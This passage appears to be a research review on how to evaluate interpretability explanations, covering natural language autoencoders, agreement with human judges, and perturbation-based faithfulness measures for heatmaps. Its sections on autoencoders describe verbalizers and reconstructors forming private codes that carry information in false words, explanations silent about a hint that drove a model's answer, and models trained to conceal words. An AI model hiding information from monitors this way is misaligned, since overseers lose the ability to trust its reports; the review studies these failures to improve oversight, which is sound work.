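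The loss doesn't require $z$ to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts of the autoencoder on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a text and writes what a language model might be thinking about at that point. This warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from ordinary language.

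Unlike BLEU against a human-written sentence, FVE depends on the target model, because a different model would produce a different $h$. But it still needs a baseline. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the input and no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder whose verbalizer read the activations at 12 consecutive positions. On average, that verbalizer's explanations included a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the input. FVEs in other papers might come from different models and layers, so they aren't directly comparable with these. But a reader who sees an FVE in this range should still ask how much of it the verbalizer could have achieved by copying the input text.

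### What the inventors found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 described the input accurately. Another Claude model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the input text. The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even though reconstruction improved a great deal.

The verbalizer's claims about the theme of a text were true more often than its claims about names or specific details. Its description of one text on Korean historical records gave the correct subject but included a false claim that the text mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

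They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, and deleting a false claim that was related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. So a claim's effect on reconstruction is somewhat related to whether it is true. But the results for individual explanations were noisy, and the researchers consider this only a weak check on any single claim.

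They also tested the verbalizer on five tasks with known answers, and its performance improved with training. They note that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five. The tasks can therefore help compare two versions of an autoencoder, but they can't show that either version reveals more than the input does.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

A replication on Qwen2.5-7B separates truth from reconstruction more clearly. In the main experiment, the researchers changed the warm start by asking Claude for descriptions that were related to the text but false, then trained the autoencoder as usual.

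| Warm start | FVE after training | Claims that a judge considered true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The share of true claims differed by a factor of about ten, while the FVE differed by only 0.02. The FVE alone gives no good reason to prefer the first autoencoder. Both percentages are low, and Anthropic's larger autoencoders did much better, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

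Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites this result and proves that a reconstruction score can never guarantee true explanations. The proof is simple. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor, and $\sigma$ any rule that exchanges texts for other texts and can be undone, such as swapping the words "snow" and "dog" everywhere. Apply the rule to everything that the verbalizer writes, and let the reconstructor undo it before reading. Then

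$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

The reconstruction and the score are exactly the same as before, but someone reading the new explanations would think that a classifier relies on the dog when it relies on the snow. The proof shows only that such an autoencoder could exist. Normal training starts from ordinary English and might rarely produce one. Among autoencoders that people train, FVE and the truth of the explanations could still be correlated.

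Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a related, non-mathematical argument that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, a librarian might find the right book from a request for "the blue one about whales by that Scottish author", even if the author is Irish.

### Changing one claim at a time

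In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested which parts of an explanation the reconstruction depends on, using a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Instead of FVE, Dingeto used the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched pairs and 1 is perfect. The explanations scored 0.84. A cosine of 0.84 corresponds very roughly to an FVE of 0.84², or 0.71, so this score should not be read as an FVE.

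Dingeto had a language model replace each of 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with a false alternative, and reconstructed the activation again after each change. He called a claim grounded if the score fell by more than a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, 2.1% of the claims were grounded, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

Dingeto treats the figure of about 2% as a lower bound, because reconstruction isn't very sensitive to small edits. In a control, a similar procedure detected only 28% of the topics that the activation was known to encode. Changing one claim at a time can also miss information that several claims carry together. If an explanation mentions Berlin, Munich and the Bundestag, replacing any one of them still leaves a text about Germany.

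Larger changes to the explanations suggest what the score depends on:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Rewording an explanation mostly preserves the score, so the score doesn't depend on exact phrases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly. The score does depend on the content words, though seemingly because they convey the overall subject rather than any one fact. Dingeto also gave the reconstructor the raw input text, which scored only 0.27. This suggests the explanations do more than repeat the input, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because this reconstructor had learned to read explanations, not raw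 text. Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor, which was trained on raw text, did much better with it.

Even a grounded claim can be false. Dingeto showed this with small models trained on template stories, where he knew every fact. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror, and this explanation had a reconstruction score of 0.94. Changing either of the false words lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the correct name lowered it by only 0.01. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, in which false words carried information that only the reconstructor could use. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

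To detect these codes, Dingeto repeated the test with a reconstructor that had never trained with this verbalizer. In the parts of the stories affected by codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't just because the new reconstructor was worse at reading explanations. Dingeto also found that someone who edits an explanation to maximize its score can insert false claims with little loss in score.

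It is less clear how common private codes are in autoencoders for real language models. Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of two released autoencoders, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B, and used them to compare explanations with possible descriptions of a conversation. On Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did about as well as Qwen's own. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's when the descriptions kept their original wording, but 18 points worse when they were paraphrased. Gemma's explanations may rely on some private convention, but the evidence is mixed.

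### How much a reader learns

A more direct test is whether a reader can use the explanation to tell a true statement from a similar false one. Denamganaï had a language model write short, accurate descriptions of about 95 conversations for each model. The language model then wrote up to eight false versions of each description by changing one or two claims, for example from trademark law to copyright law. Another language model read only the autoencoder's explanation and chose the description that the explanation supported.

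The result is the share of rivals that the true description beats. Because the rivals are edits of the true description, a judge can sometimes spot it without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore ran a negative control with explanations from other conversations and calculated

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{result with the wrong explanations}}{1-\text{result with the wrong explanations}}$$

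For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right explanations and 0.563 with the wrong ones, a gain of 12% of the possible improvement (0.052/0.437). For Gemma the gain was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%. When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 for Qwen using the explanations. So the explanations were good enough to identify a conversation but gave little help with its details. An activation oracle's answers to a generic request helped no more than the explanations did, with a gain of 19% for Gemma.

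The explanations could be true despite a low gain, because they may have omitted the relevant detail. The detail may also have been hard to find in the activation, which came from a single token near the end of the conversation. But another of Denamganaï's experiments looked at whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. A simple classifier could detect this from the activation, yet the explanations never mentioned the hint.

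More training doesn't always help. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every evaluation improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the verbalizer got worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem. They suggest that the verbalizer replaces this information with information that is more useful for reconstruction.

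An obvious remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing did this for the last 50 training steps, using a language model to check claims against the text, and accuracy improved substantially. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a text about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary verbalizer named two wrong universities, while the one trained for accuracy produced only an "academic event or presentation announcement". A vague explanation makes few false claims, so accuracy should be scored alongside detail. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does this by grading the gist and a detail separately and measuring how many names and numbers match the source text.

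But all these accuracy checks compare the verbalizer's text with the input, so a verbalizer that copied the input word for word would get an excellent score no matter which target model had read it.

### Which claims each result supports

FVE shows that a score can depend on the target model and still validate little more than the gist of an explanation. Other results support narrower or different claims:

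| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that a text-only baseline also gets | The output fits the input | Whether the verbalizer used anything else in the activations |
| Correct answers about facts that only the target model learned | Information passed from the target model into the text | Whether the target model used it for a particular output |
| High FVE | The text helps this reconstructor to identify the activation | Whether any given claim is true |
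| Lower reconstruction score after one claim changes | This reconstructor relies on that claim's wording | Whether the claim is true or part of a private code |
| The same drop with an independent reconstructor | The wording is not just a private code | Whether the claim is true and whether the target model used the information |
| Readers choose true descriptions over similar false ones | The text conveys details accurately enough to use | Whether claims about the model's reasoning are equally accurate |

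Suppose an explanation reads "the model suspects a test and plans to hide its mistake". A high FVE is some evidence that the activation is related to tests or mistakes, but very weak evidence that the model plans to hide anything.

### Generating hypotheses

Defenders of these methods can reply that an unreliable explanation can still be useful. An auditor often starts with no idea why a model did something, and a text with several wrong details may still suggest where to look.

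Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Explanations of the model's activations kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples confirmed the hypothesis, so the reliability of the explanations mattered little. The researchers also argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than a "yes" from an activation oracle, because the question put to the oracle already suggests the answer.

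*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides supporting evidence from models that were each trained to conceal a particular word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of each modified model and converted the difference into text. The text revealed the concealed word for most of the models.

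Researchers can also test a hypothesis by intervening on the target model. In the rhyming couplet example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the target model's activation. With a strong enough intervention, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although this worked cleanly only about half the time. This is much better evidence than the FVE that the model planned the rhyme, because it shows an effect on what the model writes.

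The defense covers false leads, which mainly waste the auditor's time, as long as someone checks each hypothesis before acting on it. It does not cover omissions. If the explanations leave out a hint that changed the model's answer, the auditor has no hypothesis about the hint to check and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

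## What agreement with human judges establishes

Researchers often defend an automatic score by showing that it agrees with people. If a CLIP-based score ranks explanations almost exactly as human judges do, it seems reasonable to use the score instead of the judges. Whether this agreement is any evidence of faithfulness depends mostly on the task the judges were given.

### What researchers ask people to do

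The easiest question to ask human judges is whether they find an explanation clear, convincing or satisfying. Their ratings measure plausibility, and there is no correct answer to check them against.

A harder task is to predict the target model. People study some explanations and then guess what the model will do with new inputs, which researchers call simulatability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, defines an explanation's utility as the improvement it brings:

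$$\text{Utility}=p_{\text{with}}-p_{\text{without}}$$

Utility is the share of the model's outputs that people predict correctly with the explanation, minus the share they predict correctly without it. If these shares are 75% and 60%, the utility is 0.15. The review defines debugging utility in the same way, but counts the errors people fix rather than the outputs they predict correctly. Debugging utility comes closest to measuring what a safety auditor does, though few studies measure it.

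Jacovi and Goldberg object to human ratings because people don't know how the model works. This objection is much weaker against prediction tasks, because the model's behavior determines which answers are right. Suppose one person learns about the snow-based classifier from heatmaps that highlight the ears, and another from heatmaps that highlight the snow. Shown a husky on grass, the first wrongly expects the answer "husky", while the second correctly expects "wolf". But if every test photo shows a husky on snow or a wolf on grass, both get a perfect score, so the test has to include inputs on which the rival explanations lead to different predictions.

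### When two rankings agree

Studies usually summarize agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ items without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

In this example with invented numbers, five methods explain classifiers with planted mechanisms. The methods are ranked by how much people like their explanations, by a CLIP-based score, and, in the last column, by how often they identify the right mechanism.

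| Method | People | CLIP | Accuracy on planted mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The CLIP and human rankings differ only in the order of D and E, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The squared differences add up to 22 between CLIP and accuracy, which gives a correlation of −0.1, and to 26 between the human ranking and accuracy, which gives −0.3. A paper that reported only the 0.9 would make CLIP look like an excellent way to judge the methods, even though both rankings put the least accurate method second.

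Correlations don't carry over from one pair to the next unless they are high. If a score correlates with people at $a$, and people correlate with accuracy at $b$, the score's correlation with accuracy can be anything within the range

$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If a score's correlation with human judgments is $a$ = 0.9 and those judgments' correlation with faithfulness is $b$ = 0.4, the score's correlation with faithfulness can be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.76. So a score that agrees closely with moderately good human judges could still be useless for measuring faithfulness.

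What agreement with human judges shows also depends on whether the researchers ranked methods or single explanations. Ranking methods averages over many explanations, which reduces noise but leaves few items to compare. With five methods, 5 of the 120 possible orders correlate with any given order at 0.9 or higher, so chance alone would produce such a correlation about 4% of the time. Ranking single explanations gives many more items, but the correlations are usually lower. A developer choosing a method needs results for methods, while an auditor deciding whether to believe a particular heatmap needs results for single explanations.

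### Scores that predict ratings

Many automatic scores don't even predict what people like. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactual explanations. These were tables rather than images, showing for example which features of a mushroom would have to change for a model to classify it as poisonous. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings on five questions, such as whether it was understandable or satisfying.

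Only one of seven common metrics correlated significantly with the combined ratings, at 0.31, and the other correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1. Results also varied by dataset. One metric, which measures how unrelated the changed features are, correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms but positively for obesity levels. For heart disease, no metric had a significant correlation. Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of the metrics, and on average every type of model they reported did worse than guessing the mean rating. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, but a metric would need a large correlation to replace human raters.

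One of the seven metrics checks whether the edit changed the features that another explanation method identified as most important to the model. This metric comes closest to measuring faithfulness. Its low correlation with the ratings doesn't count against it, because people who haven't seen the model's behavior can't tell whether an explanation describes that behavior correctly.

Studies of written explanations have found similar results. In 2021, Clinciu and colleagues compared automatic scores with people's ratings of how clear and informative explanations of probability diagrams were. Scores based on a language model's representations, such as BERTScore, agreed with the ratings better than the overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE did. On questions about images, *e-ViL* found only weak correlations between overlap scores and human ratings. Both results help researchers choose a score that reflects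 how good a text seems to readers. The 58 people in Görgün and colleagues' user study mainly judged how well they could interpret VITAL's images, so their preference supports a similar claim about how interpretable feature visualizations seem to viewers.

If no existing score predicts ratings well, researchers can train one. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) collected 24 people's ratings of about 21,000 explanations. One question was whether the explanation matched how the rater would explain the class, which is close to a definition of plausibility. They then trained a network, called the PASTA-score, to predict the ratings. For a heatmap, the network takes the class label and a representation, produced by CLIP or a similar model, of the photo with the heatmap laid over it.

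On explanations it hadn't seen in training, the best version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the ratings for this question. A single rater's answers correlated at 0.84 with the most common answer, although this is somewhat inflated because each rater's own vote helps determine that answer. The network is therefore a rough substitute for a human rater.

For the same question, the ratings themselves correlated at only 0.03 to 0.11 with four versions of a faithfulness measure that alters parts of the image and records how the model's confidence changes. That measure has its own problems, so the low correlations don't show that the raters were wrong, but they do mean that neither measure can replace the other.

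Kazmierczak and colleagues also tried using the PASTA-score to improve explanations. When they picked the highest-scoring method for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 for the average method, so following human preferences didn't reduce faithfulness. They then modified RISE, a heatmap method that hides random parts of an image, to optimize for the PASTA-score. In one of two examples, optimizing for this score alone raised it from 4.13 to 4.32 out of 5 but lowered faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap marked areas that hadn't mattered before and left out others that had. In the second example, faithfulness barely changed. Two images are too few to show how common the problem is, but the researchers warn that optimizing only for preferences neglects the model's true behavior.

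### Scores that predict what people can do

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked the same people for both ratings and predictions. They divided 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology into three groups, each of which saw heatmaps from a different method: GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME (the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on their wolf classifier). For each of 12 classes, participants looked at three photos with heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and predicted which of six further photos it would classify correctly.

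The groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction or trust. But they did differ in what they could predict:

| Method | Average error of accuracy estimates | Wrong predictions about photos | Best value on automatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 of 7 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 of 7 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 of 7 |

The GradCAM group's accuracy estimates were significantly better than those of both other groups, although for predictions about individual photos only its advantage over the LIME group was significant. This advantage did not appear in the ratings or the automatic measures. The ratings showed no difference between the methods, and Guided Backpropagation, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, did best on the automatic measures. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether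 any of the methods helped.

Kares and colleagues also checked within each group whether heatmaps with better scores led to better estimates, and the results were inconsistent. One faithfulness measure, Insertion, reveals a blurred photo's pixels in the heatmap's order of importance and records how quickly the classifier's confidence rises. For LIME, estimates were worse when heatmaps had better Insertion scores. For two methods, estimates were better when more of the heatmap lay inside a box around the object, even though this score measures agreement with a human annotation rather than faithfulness. Perhaps people reasoned that a classifier that relies on the object is probably accurate, which is often true of ordinary classifiers. The same reasoning would make people trust the snow-based classifier most when the heatmap wrongly highlighted the object.

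Kares and colleagues report that two earlier studies, by Nguyen and colleagues in 2021 and by Kim and colleagues in 2022 (the HIVE evaluation framework), found that such overlap doesn't indicate how well heatmaps help people judge whether a prediction is correct.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest study of this kind, with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photos with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photos without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps at this stage matters because participants could otherwise predict perfectly from a heatmap that encoded the answer in its colors, without learning how the classifier works.

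There were three tasks. One used a wolf and husky classifier that relied on the background, and half of the examples showed it making mistakes, so people who relied on their own knowledge of dogs would do badly. Another used leaves from two plant families that amateurs can't easily tell apart. The last used photos of kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. Colin and colleagues measured utility as a ratio instead of a difference, dividing participants' accuracy by that of people who never saw heatmaps:

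| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (average of gradients for noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control: eye-catching regions, found without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

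On the first task, people who had learned from GradCAM's heatmaps correctly predicted about 82% of the classifier's answers on average, compared with 62% for people who had seen no heatmaps. The control group shows that this gain didn't come only from a colorful picture making people pay more attention. No method helped on the fox task, so a method's usefulness in one setting is poor evidence of its usefulness in another.

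Colin and colleagues then compared utility with Deletion, a common faithfulness measure that removes the most important pixels first and records how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. The relation, if any, was slightly negative, and the least useful methods on the first two tasks were among the best by Deletion. This could mean that people can't use the most faithful heatmaps, or that Deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness, since removing pixels produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

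LPIPS was more informative. Colin and colleagues used it to compare the regions that a method highlighted in photos of one class with those it highlighted in photos of the other. The more alike these regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped. They think this is because a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of that part matter. If the heatmaps highlight the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the length, shape or color of the ears matters. A perceptual score may therefore help predict when heatmaps will be useless to people, though the three tasks differed in many other ways.

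Studies of whether explanations help people find a classifier's faults are less encouraging. Colin and colleagues describe one that used synthetic images, so the researchers knew which attributes biased the classifier. Neither counterfactual images nor concept-based explanations helped people identify those attributes better than they could without explanations.

### Predicting which images activate a unit

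In a similar task for single units of a network, participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) provides a dataset of more than 130,000 responses to such tasks. It also reports that two simple properties, how concentrated a unit's activation is within an image and how rarely the unit is active, didn't usefully predict how well people would do.

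Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had more success with image similarity. Their Machine Interpretability Score replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model that imitates people's judgments of how similar two images are. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and the images in a set $E$. The probability of choosing correctly is

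$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

Here $q^+$ is the new image that activates the unit more, and $q^-$ is the other new image. $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the sets of strongly and weakly activating images. The constant $\alpha$ is fitted to human data, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The choice is probably correct if each new image looks more like its own set than the other image does. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

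The score's rank correlation with people's results was 0.94 when Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine models, some tested under more than one condition, and 0.80 when they compared 767 individual units. They estimate that even a perfect score could reach only about 0.82 for units, because each human result comes from only about 30 participants. They also used the score to pick new units that people should find especially easy or hard, then tested 236 people, who did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest. This is stronger evidence than a correlation on existing data because they made the prediction before the test.

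When people predict which of two new images activates a unit more strongly, the target model's activations determine the correct answer, which isn't true of ratings. The score therefore provides some evidence about the model, but it is limited. Both images are extreme cases, so people could score perfectly without knowing how the unit responds to images in between. They also don't need to know which feature shared by the unit's strongest images activates it. If the examples are real images ranked by the network, a low score means that people can't see the pattern, not that the examples are unfaithful.

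Zimmermann and colleagues hope that developers will train networks to be more interpretable by optimizing for the score. The score might then stop agreeing with human judgments, because training could produce units that score well under DreamSim without becoming clearer to people. Researchers would have to repeat the human tests on the new networks.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also uses people's judgments to estimate whether a description matches a neuron's activations across all inputs, not just those that activate it most strongly. This is a good use of human judgment because people can reliably say whether a photo contains snow, and the network's activations then determine whether "snow" was the right description.

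### Language models in place of participants

Prediction studies with people are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, uses the improvement in a model's predictions to estimate how useful explanations are to people.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, show how this can go wrong. They gave language models explanations of how a text classifier had labeled some examples, then asked them to predict its labels for new texts, half of which the classifier had labeled wrongly. On several datasets, a language model given only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7, mostly by doing the classification task itself and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations usually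 improved the score little. For one set of professions, explanations that counted "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against "dentist" led to the same average score as explanations that counted "teeth" as evidence for it.

An earlier version of the test replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" to prevent this. Poché and colleagues then tried a negative control whose explanations only name the class, so readers learn that "Class_1" means "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier works. The control outscored every real method they compared it with.

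Explanations can still contain useful information. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models predicted another model's answers to follow-up questions. Both did better after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. The average improvement was about 0.31 for a weaker judge and 0.15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. People saw the explanations only in the second phase. Colin and colleagues had criticized this order in earlier work because practice alone could improve the second result. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), however, more fluent rewrites by a language model weren't reliably more useful to a judge than the original explanations, and plain templates that quoted the most influential sentence worked considerably better.

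An explanation can help readers predict a model's answers without being faithful. Suppose a model outputs that Aristotle didn't use a laptop because laptops are a modern invention. A reader can then predict its answer about Plato, even if the model retrieved the first answer from memory and generated the reason afterwards.

### What a high correlation can validate

The best argument for human judgments is that somebody has to use the explanation. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all a classifier's parameters would be entirely faithful, but nobody could understand it. If two methods are equally faithful, a developer should choose the one that people find clearer, and a score validated against human ratings can help her choose.

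Some researchers go further and argue that faithful explanations are also easier to understand. *ConEx* (2026) introduces a heatmap method that scored best on measures of both faithfulness and understandability, and presents this as support. But one method's results are weak evidence about whether more faithful methods are generally easier to understand, and Colin and colleagues found no such pattern.

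Agreement with human judges is evidence of faithfulness only if the model's behavior determines which of their answers are right. A score that correlated at 0.9 with how well explanations helped people predict the outputs of faulty classifiers would be worth taking seriously, provided that uninformative explanations didn't help just as much. The same correlation with people's ratings of the explanations would not be, because raters might have preferred an explanation that highlighted an animal's ears even if the classifier didn't use them.

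People can predict a classifier's answers well from an explanation that is slightly wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier responded to snow or to any light background at the bottom of the photo. Someone who learned that it relies on snow would predict nearly all of its answers correctly, and only an unusual photo, such as one taken on white sand, would reveal the error. Poor predictions don't necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong. The heatmaps of the foxes may have marked exactly the right pixels and still left people unable to tell what feature of those pixels the classifier responded to.

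## Measures that query the model, and how to test them against known answers

When people use an explanation to predict a classifier's answers, they check the explanation against the model's behavior. Software can do a similar check by changing something, running the model again and testing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Unlike BLEU or FID, such a measure can give a different result when the target model is replaced but the explanation stays the same. It can still be wrong, so researchers need ways to test the measure too.

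### The main measures

Most of these measures edit the input. Let $s(x)$ be the score that the target model gives its original answer for the input $x$, such as its probability for "husky", and let $R$ be the pixels or words that an explanation marks as important. Two common measures are

$$\text{Comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\text{ without }R)$$

$$\text{Sufficiency}=s(x)-s(R\text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the marked features. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the marked features alone produce nearly the original score.

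Deletion and insertion, the two heatmap measures from the studies with people, average the model's score over each step of blackening pixels (deletion) or restoring them (insertion). A low average is good for deletion, because it means the score fell early, and a high average is good for insertion.

Infidelity also uses the sizes of the importance values:

$$\text{Infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

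$\phi$ is the list of importance values, $I$ is a randomly chosen change to the input, and $\phi^\top I$ is the drop in score that the explanation predicts. A lower squared error is better. If the predicted drop is 0.5 and the real drop is 0.6, the squared error is 0.01.

A researcher can also intervene on the model's internal activations. For a unit $u$ with activation $h_u$,

$$\text{Effect}_u=s(x)-s\big(x;\ h_u\leftarrow h_u(x')\big)$$

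The last term is the model's score for $x$ after the researcher replaces the unit's activation with its activation for another input, $x'$. Suppose the claim is that a unit detects snow and that the classifier uses this unit to recognize huskies. Replacing the unit's activation for a snowy photo with its activation for a photo without snow should then lower the probability of "husky". Editing the snow out of the photo couldn't test this claim about one unit, because it would change thousands of activations at once.

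### Opposite rankings from the same model

The small model that Shanklin and colleagues constructed shows how such measures come to disagree. It has four input features, all of them present in the input. Rescaled to probabilities, some of its scores are:

| Features present | Probability of the original answer |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 |
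| 1 and 2 | 0.05 |

Explanation A marks features 2 and 3 as important, and explanation B marks features 3 and 4.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65 | 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| B | 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

Explanation A is more faithful by sufficiency, and B by comprehensiveness. A third explanation, which ranks features 1 and 2 highest, scores best on infidelity when it is computed by removing one feature at a time. Removing feature 1 lowers the probability by 0.60, and removing any other single feature lowers it by at most 0.15. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a probability of only 0.05, because feature 1's effect depends mostly on the other features being present.

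Real heatmap methods produce the same kind of conflict. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, scored 11 methods on ImageNet photos. These are the ranks of four of them, with 1 the best (FUD is the researchers' own measure, described below):

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Infidelity | FUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Search Attribution | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
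| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 5 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Gradient | 10 | 6 | 11 | 5 |

Iterative Search Attribution came first on two well-known faithfulness measures. Someone promoting it could truthfully report only those results, so a reader would need to ask how it did on the others.

### Inputs unlike anything the model learned from

Deleting a pixel means replacing it with something else, because an image must have a value at every position. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white cats. Blackening the fur of a black cat doesn't remove the evidence for "black cat" and may add to it.

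The edited photo may also be unlike anything in the training data. If the classifier's confidence falls, the heatmap may have marked the pixels that matter, or the confidence may have fallen only because the photo is so unfamiliar.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, show that this is a practical problem. They edited randomly chosen pixels and found that classifiers changed their answers even when most of the object was still visible. They then measured how well three ways of editing separate real heatmap methods from random maps. After rescaling each measure's results to run from 0 to 1, they calculated the average distance between the real methods and the random maps:

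| How the pixels are edited | ResNet | VGG | AlexNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurred | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Replaced with the average color | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

For AlexNet, replacing pixels with the average color hardly separated real methods from random ones. Blurring worked fairly well for ViT but poorly for AlexNet. Because an edit that works for one network may not work for another, a paper that reports a deletion score has to say how it edited the pixels. All three ways of editing ranked SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks (the first three columns). Cohen and colleagues suspect this is because SmoothGrad's heatmaps are scattered across the photo, so editing the marked pixels produces especially unnatural images.

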